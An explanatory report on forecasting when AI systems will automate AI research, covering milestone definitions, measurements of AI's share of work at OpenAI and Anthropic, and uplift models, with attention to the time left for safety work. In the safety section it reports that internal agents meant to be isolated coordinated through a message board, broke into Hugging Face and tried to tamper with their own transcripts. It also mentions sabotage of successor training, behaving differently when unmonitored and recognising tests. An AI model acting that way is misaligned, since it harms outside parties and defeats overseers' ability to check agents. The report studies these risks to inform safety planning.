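# Forecasting when AI will automate AI research, and how much time that leaves for safety work

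## What automating AI research means and why the date matters for safety

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of making AI systems more capable, including choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and analysing results. Until a few years ago, people did almost all of it. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it was making strong progress toward building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

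AI research can be automated to different degrees. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) counts any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D as automation, and reserves "full automation" for the case where AI systems drive the entire process. The report came out of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Forecasters try to predict when companies will reach full automation or come close to it. The date matters for safety because safeguards have to work before research runs faster than people can check it.

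### One research cycle

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. The standard US list, O\*NET, covers about 1,000 occupations but describes research jobs too loosely to be much use here. The research group Epoch AI therefore made a list for AI research alone, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which contains more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

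Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long programming jobs. A team lead decides to spend a month and a share of the company's chips on the problem, and drops another project to make room. A researcher designs a remedy, such as a set of practice problems on which the model earns credit only if its whole program works, and writes down which comparison would show that the remedy helps. Engineers build it by writing the training code and assembling the problems. Someone then runs the training, watching it for days to notice when it goes wrong and restarting it after a machine fails. Afterwards, the researcher analyses whether the model became a better programmer or only got better at these particular problems. Finally, the team communicates its findings in a memo, which the lead reads before deciding whether to use the method in the company's main training run.

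AI is taking over these phases at different rates. It took over writing code early. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's research agents produced. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) Deciding and designing require research taste, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists taste among the things people still do better than AI. These differences matter for any forecast because the phases that AI cannot do take up a growing share of researchers' time and eventually limit the speed of the whole cycle.

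### The inputs to progress

A research cycle uses labor and computing power ("compute"). The labor is thinking, coding and judging, whether a person or an AI system does it. The compute goes mainly to experiments, the many trial runs that test whether an idea works, and to training the models that the company will actually use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also counts training data and the compute needed to run AI systems that do research. Each of these systems occupies chips that could be used for something else.

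The labor and the experiments mostly produce software efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. It rises as algorithms and training methods improve. On one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had shrunk by a factor of 700 by 2026.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains its next model with four times the computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. The measure is popular with forecasters because it puts more chips and better methods on a single scale. But it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Epoch AI points out that it is largely a guess how much effective compute a model needs before it can do a top researcher's job.

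### Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress

Labor uplift and overall acceleration are easy to confuse. Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI than without it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve compared with a stated earlier rate. Overall acceleration is always smaller than the labor uplift that causes it.

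*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had thought twice as fast, the bomb would not have arrived in half the time. The project also needed uranium and plutonium, and faster physicists would not have made the factories produce them any sooner. Chips are a similar constraint on AI research.

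Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation organisation METR, worked through a rough case of how far apart the two numbers can be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she asks how much labor uplift it would take to double the pace of capability progress.

Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so all of the extra growth in effective compute has to come from software efficiency. For total growth to double, software must improve three times as fast as before if it had been providing half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if it had been providing two thirds. Cotra starts with an estimate in that range, then widens it to between two and three times because some of the speed-up may have causes other than AI.

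But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. On the simple assumption that labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor uplift has to be about the square of the software speed-up, which puts it between four and nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and later ones take more work. This raises Cotra's figure for today to about ten.

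The number is very uncertain, as she says. It depends heavily on weighting labor and experiments equally. If labor gets two thirds of the weight, a threefold software speed-up requires an uplift of about five instead of nine. The more robust point is that a company's staff can truthfully report working many times faster while its models improve only twice as fast as before.

Cotra describes an uplift of ten as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is a bigger gain than giving every researcher nine colleagues, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

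### The feedback loop

AI research differs from most work that AI might automate in that its product is better AI. The loop runs like this:

1. A company puts its best model to work on research.
2. The research goes faster, so software efficiency rises faster.
3. The next model is therefore more capable than it would otherwise have been, even on the same chips.
4. The company puts that model to work on research, where it does more of the tasks and does them better, and the cycle starts again.

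Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some, including Anthropic, use the term only for the end state, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself. In the broader sense, RSI means that AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. The broader sense is more useful for forecasting because the speed-up can become large well before AI can do every research task.

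As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" through his writing in the 2000s.

Good was too confident when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Feedback is common in technology. For example, engineers design new computer chips using software that runs on the previous generation of chips, and this has not caused an explosion. Chan and colleagues see two differences with AI. AI systems could take over far more of the work than a design tool does, and a company can redeploy improved software almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

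They also describe four frictions that weaken this feedback. Ideas get harder to find. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and neither supply grows just because researchers work faster. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some steps take time, especially training runs for the largest models, which can last three months or more. Whether the loop speeds up, holds steady or fades depends on how strong the feedback is compared with these frictions. Working that out takes mathematical models and data that companies mostly keep to themselves.

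### Why the date matters for safety

Once AI systems do most of the research, people may lose the ability to check it. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce less that a person can read and to leave less time for reading it. Anthropic says that human review becomes the bottleneck in its own work if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company can then either slow down to the speed of its reviewers or let work through unread, and close competition makes the second option tempting. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research will gradually lose the expertise to notice what is wrong with it.

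A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might interfere with the training of its own successor without anyone noticing. That is still speculation, but a milder failure of oversight has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done, which are among the main things people read to check on agents.

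Faster progress also leaves less time to respond to dangers that people do notice. Some defences can keep up, since AI can help find and repair software flaws as well as exploit them. Others, such as vaccines, cannot. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but people still have to manufacture the vaccine and administer it one person at a time, while the virus spreads by itself.

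The other, more hopeful reason the date matters is that a system that can do AI research can presumably do safety research too, including work on alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values). Anthropic's agents have already carried out one open-ended safety project in which people did little beyond choosing the problem and the scoring. OpenAI gives this prospect as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, though it says it cannot assume safety will progress as fast as capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts share this worry.

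Much of capability research has a clear score, such as whether code runs faster or a model passes a test. It is much harder to score whether a model will behave well when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Relying on AI systems to do safety research is also somewhat circular. People must either check the research or have good reason to trust the systems that did it, and checking gets harder as research speeds up.

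The date of full automation affects whether safeguards will be ready in time. If a safeguard needs three more years of human work from the end of 2026, it will be ready if full automation arrives in 2031 but not if it arrives in 2028, unless AI help shortens the work. The safety window can mean either the time between now and the point by which safeguards must work, or the amount of safety work that fits into that time. These two measures can differ, because a short period with a lot of trustworthy AI help might allow more safety work than a long one without it.

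### What forecasters disagree about, and how they proceed

Forecasters disagree about both the date and how sharp the change will be. At the 2025 workshop, participants with firm views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced systems. The other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier, perhaps because the returns to research shrink, because a few tasks that are hard to automate limit overall progress, or because progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

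Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence the other finds convincing. At the time, for example, AI systems were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw a defect in the software tools that would soon be fixed.

Newer evidence has narrowed the disagreement a little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's capability progress over the past year was about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is just another programming tool. It did not settle whether this was a one-time increase or the first of several. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI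 far more capable than people in every domain, within a year. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used less precise public data and found that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

To forecast a date, a forecaster first chooses a milestone, because "automating AI research" can mean anything from writing all the code to running the laboratory. The forecaster then measures how much of the research AI systems already do and whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. The next steps are to extend a trend from those measurements to the milestone and model how automation would change that trend along the way. The forecaster compares the resulting date with what experts expect, checks how accurate their earlier forecasts were, and then estimates how much time is left for safety work. Finally, the forecaster can examine the dates and safety thresholds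 that companies announce for themselves, and whether an outsider could tell if a company had met them.

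## Choosing the milestone to forecast

"AI automates AI research" can describe several events that may happen years apart. A company might stop needing programmers while it still needs people to choose its experiments. Later, its AI systems might be able to run the whole laboratory by themselves, though more slowly than with human help. Eventually, human involvement might only hinder the research. A forecaster would give each of these events a different date.

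The choice of milestone matters more the sooner the forecaster expects the event. Cotra (2026) argues in *Six milestones for AI automation* that when the event is only a few years off, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast (the time until the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened). In rough guesses on her blog Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, she expected AI systems to become barely able to do AI research without people within a couple of years, and to contribute more to it than people do a couple of years after that. Within another year, she expected research to go faster without people. Depending on the definition, the wait was about two, four or five years. The same gaps would hardly matter if all three events were forty years away.

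### The main definitions

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a series of milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). An Automated Coder (AC) could replace a company's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could replace the researchers too, so it also needs research taste. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would match or beat leading human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work, far beyond AI research.

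Cotra proposed a different test in January 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. Under her test, AI R&D is fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She says the 25% threshold is fairly arbitrary.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counts tasks instead. The milestone in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is the point at which AI can do 99% of AI R&D work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation" (ASARA), which could handle the entire development cycle independently, from posing research questions to testing and refining new AI systems.

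| Milestone | Test | What would count as evidence | Who could observe it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, AI Futures Project | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | AI systems finish large coding projects alone; engineers work perhaps 20 times faster with AI | Managers and engineers at the company | Research taste: people may still choose every experiment |
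| Superhuman AI Researcher, AI Futures Project | The company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Experiments that AI systems choose teach the company as much as those its best people choose, for the same compute | Research leads, or investigators with deep access | Work outside AI research, such as making chips |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, AI Futures Project | AI matches or beats the leading experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work | AI beats leading experts in many unrelated professions | Employers and outside testers, once they have access | Physical work, and whether employers adopt the AI |
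| Full automation, Cotra | Dismissing all technical staff would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25% | Research programmes run for months without people at close to the usual speed | People inside the company | Which tasks people still do better |
| 99% automation, Kwa | AI can do 99% of AI R&D tasks | Work logs; trials that compare researchers with and without AI | The company, or outsiders who get its data | How much the last 1% matters; research taste as a separate skill |
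| ASARA, Eth and Davidson | AI systems can handle the whole development cycle independently | AI systems develop a better successor without human help | The company; outsiders see only the finished model | Speed and cost compared with human researchers |

TED-AI is the hardest of these milestones to define. The AI Futures Project's more exact definition is an AI system that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, if it arrived today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries that this is weaker than the group intended. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he adds that the AI must also beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that can be done remotely.

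### What a company would rather give up

The tests for AC and SAR rest on a preference, such as whether a manager would rather lose the engineers than the AI. Their main advantage is that nobody has to list tasks and decide how much each one counts. Fixing a routine bug and choosing the design of the next model are both tasks, but a bad design choice can waste months. A manager who would rather lose the engineers has already taken such differences into account.

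A preference test compares a company that has only AI with one that has only people. Cotra's test compares the AI-only company with one that has both, which can give a very different result. Suppose a company with people and AI makes progress at a rate of 100, which would drop to 20 without AI and to 30 without people. The company should prefer to keep the AI, a point that Cotra calls parity. But dismissing all the people would still slow progress by 70%, which is far from her 25% threshold.

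The two losses need not add up to 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. In Cotra's example of farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people because tractors can't farm by themselves. The machines are indispensable but have not reached what she calls adequacy, the point at which they can produce anything at all without people.

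Outsiders cannot observe the result of a preference test. No company is going to work for a month without its engineers and another month without its AI to compare the losses. Managers can say which they would rather keep, but they would be guessing, and they may have commercial reasons to slant their answer. Cotra points out that even the company itself could fail to notice adequacy, because nobody would bother to hand research over to systems that can barely do it.

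Forecasters therefore use a measurable stand-in. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess is that AC arrives when AI makes software engineers 20 times faster, while the group's full model gives 32 times. If the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed, these figures are only three or four months apart, which is small compared with the gaps between milestones. It is harder to know whether either figure corresponds to the preference.

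The details of a test can also change while its name stays the same. In the AI Futures Project's earlier work, a SAR had to match a company's best researchers working 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The 2025 definition only requires a SAR to match the best researchers. It also limits a SAR to 1% of the company's compute and an AC to 5%. Without such a limit, an AI system could pass by using so many chips that none were left for experiments.

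### How much the last few per cent matter

The share of tasks that AI has automated is easier to measure than a preference. Kwa suggests examining records of real work with AI agents, running controlled trials, asking staff how much AI helps them, and counting what companies automate each year. The result still depends on how the job is divided into tasks. On a list of about sixty equally weighted tasks, roughly the length of Epoch AI's, each task is more than 1% of the total, so AI would have to do all of them to reach 99%.

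The threshold matters a great deal because people must do whatever AI cannot. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its share so quickly that only the human share takes any time. If *f* is the share AI can do, then

labor speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*).

When AI can do 90% of the work, research labor goes ten times faster. At 99% it goes a hundred times faster, so the step from 90% to 99% speeds it up by another factor of ten.

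That step could also take years. In Kwa's model, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Under his range of assumptions, effective compute must grow between 36-fold and 24,000-fold for that share to rise from 90% to 99%. At the rate he assumed for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, this would take between one and a half and four years, or less if automation sped up progress along the way, as he expects. Still, a forecaster who says "nearly all" without specifying 90% or 99% leaves room for a large error.

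ASARA avoids the counting problem because the systems must handle the whole cycle. But the definition sets no minimum speed, so read literally, it would include a system that needed ten years to build a slightly better successor. In April 2026, Cotra thought AI agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks, but she did not rule out that tens of thousands of them, writing terrible code for years, might advance the field a bit. Eth and Davidson clearly mean something much stronger, since they expect that soon after ASARA arrives, companies will run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

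### One forecaster's dates

Greenblatt's forecasts from spring 2026 show how much the date can depend on the milestone, even with the same forecaster and evidence. His median for parity in AI R&D was early 2031. His median for parity in everything needed to build AI systems and win wars, including mining, manufacturing and strategy, was late 2034. His median for TED-AI was also in 2034, about three and a half years after AI R&D parity.

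Greenblatt's forecast depends less on how strict the test is than on which work AI must take over. He gave a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028, and perhaps 26% for a much harder test, in which dismissing all the humans slows progress by only about 5%. He evidently expects AI to pass the harder test soon after reaching parity.

Greenblatt's median for the wait between AI R&D parity and TED-AI is about 1.75 years, if parity comes before 2035, even though his median dates for the two milestones are three and a half years apart. The two figures differ because each stage has some chance of taking very long. Suppose two stages each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but the chance that both are quick is only 36%, so the median for finishing both is eleven years. Subtracting the first stage's median from the median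 for both gives ten years for a second stage that will probably take one. Anyone planning safety work around the time between two milestones therefore needs a forecast of the wait itself.

Forecasters have since changed their dates, but their forecasts still differ by milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, while giving TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

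### Capability, internal use and effect

A forecast date for automated AI research can refer to when AI systems become able to do the research, when a company lets them do it, or when the results change something outside the company. Suppose that in March a company finishes training a model that could run nearly all its research. The staff spend until September building tools for the model and learning when to trust it. The better models that follow reach customers the next year, and factories and hospitals take longer to change how they work. A forecaster could reasonably date automation to March, September or some later year.

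AI systems can be capable of work that people don't yet use them for. Greenblatt found that fairly simple software for organising AI agents let existing models complete much larger programming jobs than most users were getting from them. A company under competitive pressure can also hand over work that its AI systems do badly. For safety, when a company hands its research over to AI internally may matter more than when AI becomes capable of doing it, because people start to lose track of the research at the handover.

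Outsiders see little of how AI companies use AI internally. METR's investigators had deep access to Anthropic, but Cotra notes that their public report omits most of the evidence they found most informative. Nor can anyone infer the effect on progress from heavy internal use alone, since AI can write nearly all of a company's code while experiments still limit the pace of research.

Effects outside the company are easier to see but come later. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect very capable systems soon but a slow transformation of the world afterwards. They can agree with a worried forecaster about when the capability will arrive and still disagree about nearly everything that follows. She suggests asking how many years of progress at the old human pace AI will produce in each calendar year, in fields such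 as batteries, materials and robotics, once it can do all their intellectual work.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes three milestones: the development of a capable system, the time when people are no longer functionally involved in AI R&D, and a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last matters greatly for safety, but people might recognise it only in hindsight.

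### What to write down before giving a date

A forecaster can settle most of these ambiguities in advance by recording a few choices:

- **The test and its number.** "Dismissing all technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%" is a usable test, and "full automation" is not. Company labels such as OpenAI's "research intern" need the same work. Greenblatt had to write his own definition of Anthropic's "powerful AI" before he could put a probability on it, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*
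- **Whose work, and compared with whom.** The work might be coding, all of AI research or all remote jobs. The comparison might be with a company's present staff or with the world's best researchers, and with or without their AI tools.
- **The resources.** This includes how much compute the AI systems may use and how long the company has to reorganise around them.
- **Capability, internal use or effect.** If the date refers to use, the forecaster should say how much of the work people must have handed over.
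- **The conditions.** In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt allowed for ordinary regulation but mostly left out aggressive government action to slow AI down.
- **The evidence and the judge.** If only the company can tell whether the event has happened, the forecast should name something an outsider could check, or an auditor who would have access.
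- **The probability and the day of writing.** A median and a 10% chance are very different claims, and both age quickly. Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she already considered the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

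## Measuring how much research AI systems already do

A forecast that extends a trend has to start from an estimate of how much AI research AI systems do today. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are a poor guide to that. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, would not satisfy the people who maintain the software.

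In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from their own research organisations. These mostly measure what AI contributes to research, such as hours, code and completed tasks, rather than whether models improve faster as a result. That takes longer to measure because a gain in capability shows up only in a new model, as METR (2026) points out.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI published its figures on 6 September 2026, when it claimed to have built an automated "research intern". In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

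Running time is a crude measure of work. An agent that runs for six hours without making progress counts for more than one that finds a serious bug in ten minutes. The total also includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start, so dividing one job among several of them can raise the figure even if no more work gets done. The figure would fall if a better model did the same jobs in half the time.

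Spending is at least a sign that researchers find agents useful. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices for its own models, so its researchers may use agents for jobs that an outside customer wouldn't think worth the money. The large gap between the median and the top tenth suggests that a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the 3.1 agent-workdays.

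In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably. Researchers were asking their colleagues for help less often, and one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it is harder to inflate than a count of agent-hours because it concerns work that people no longer have to do.

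High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. OpenAI measured that share in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This makes planning look smaller than it is, because a decision to drop a project fits in a paragraph, while the code for a training run can fill thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision, planning might still be a small share of their tokens. The better evidence that people do the planning is OpenAI's statement that they still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

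OpenAI's most useful measurement may be how often agents succeed. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of real tasks and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The statistic does not separate one-line corrections from rescues of failing tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and these may well include much of the open-ended research.

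### Code and AI-led work at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported both figures in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

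Claude could write 90% of the code without making engineers ten times as productive. Productivity would rise that much only if the total amount of useful code had stayed the same and the engineers' only job had been to type it. In a post, Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. One reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of whatever they submit, whoever wrote it. That is a fair point about quality, but well-written code can still have little value.

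Anthropic has also tried to measure research work as a whole. It used a 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI developed to rate the tasks on its own list. According to the glossary site Envisioning, 0 means that AI adds nothing and 5 means that it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads under human supervision.

Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share for February at under 1%, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives 1% for March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, which must include some of the work Claude led, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. None of the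 work was fully autonomous.

When Claude rates how much of the work Claude does, it may share the blind spots of the systems it is rating or overestimate their contribution. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

A small change in how work is divided can also move it from "collaborates" to "leads". For example, a researcher who used to plan each experiment and have Claude carry it out might now have Claude draft the plan and then approve it. The rating would change, though the researcher may have saved only half an hour. If much of the work was just below the boundary in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of it into "leads". The rise to 26% is still strong evidence that Claude's role changed within half a year, but it is weaker evidence about how much faster the research went. Extrapolating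 linearly from 1% and 26% to 100% would also be unwise, because the remaining work is probably harder to hand over.

### Why more code does not mean equally more research

A researcher might spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 22 hours instead of 40, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast, because the other work would still take 20 hours.

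If every project needed the same amount of code as before, this researcher could never produce more than twice as much code either. So when a company's code output grows eightfold, people must be writing code they would not previously have thought worth the effort. Some of it will be valuable, such as an extra check on an experiment. But people were already writing the most valuable code when coding was slow, so the additional code is likely to be worth less per line.

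Kwa (2026) tried to work out what such an increase implies. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, and AI helps only with the code. If *M* is the growth in code output and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, their uplift is

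*U* = *M*ᵝ.

With half their time on coding, *β* is 0.5, and the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that extra code can make up for other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is 1 in the simple model. It is lower if extra code is of little use without more of the other work, and higher if code and other work can largely replace each other. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, but it matters very little for an eightfold increase in code.

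If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. For their code output to have grown eightfold, coding must then have become about 23 times faster when *σ* is 0.5, which frees a lot of time for the rest of their job. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and coding needs to have become only about five times faster. The two cases give almost the same uplift.

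This result holds only because eight is close to the square of the mathematical constant *e*, about 7.4, so it does not hold for the 45-fold increase in Anthropic's filing. The last column of the table below applies Kwa's formulas to that increase.

| How well extra code replaces other work | Uplift if code output grows 8-fold | Uplift if code output grows 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | 2.75 | 3.7 |
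| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Well (*σ* = 2) | 2.9 | 12 |

A forecaster who starts from the newer figure could therefore defend an uplift of 4 or of 12. The two code figures are also hard to compare. One measures code per contributor relative to the 2021–2024 average, while the other measures code per engineer relative to 2024 alone. Growth between the spring and the summer may therefore account for only part of the jump from 8 to 45.

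All of this assumes that a line of code is worth the same whoever wrote it, but AI may use more lines for the same job. In an experiment in early 2025, developers with AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Claude's code is about 1.8 times as long as a person's, Anthropic's eightfold increase is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for length. Kwa then gets an uplift of around two, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. Researchers might also be writing code because it has become fun. At METR, Kwa has seen people make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

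On the other hand, AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. An uplift of 2.5 seems reasonable for mid-2026, with wide error bars, and is clearly far below eight.

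### Asking researchers, and timing them

The most direct way to find out how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. Anthropic did this in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by four. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, explains that if this were literally true, Anthropic should be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee work four times as fast without them. The post is skeptical that the true figure is so high, and says that automation should be expected much sooner if it is.

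People can be badly wrong about their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

That slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025, so it is now out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect, with ranges from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

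The true gains were probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which also paid only a third as much per hour as the first one. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Timing also became unreliable because developers worked on other things while an agent ran.

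TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large gain. This suggests that the developers' expectations had some basis, and that the tasks they withheld would probably have raised the average.

METR also tried a cheaper method that does not require anyone to give up AI. A researcher there took 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) reported time savings ranging from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, including tasks they might otherwise have skipped, so they are best read as an upper bound on the gain in productivity.

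Surveys are hard to interpret partly because "faster" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20. AI made the researcher 20 times faster on that task, but if the dashboard was worth only two hours of ordinary work, the gain in value was twofold.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

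Few of the people METR emailed responded, and its sample was not limited to staff of leading AI companies, so these medians can't be used to directly correct Anthropic's fourfold figure. They do show that asking about speed can produce a much higher number than asking about value. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they survey managers or productivity specialists rather than the researchers themselves.

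### What else companies could measure

Each of these measurements can mislead by itself, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track fourteen indicators. Some concern how much research AI does, and others concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

| Indicator | What it would measure | How it can mislead |
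|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing ideas | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Comparative trials | Results of people alone, AI alone and both together | Results depend on the participants' skill |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often a company's checks catch an AI system that has orders to sabotage research | AI systems may behave differently without such orders |
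| Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, cheat or sabotage | Models increasingly recognise tests |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | The gain may have causes other than AI |
| Staff surveys | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps | People misjudge their own productivity |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it |
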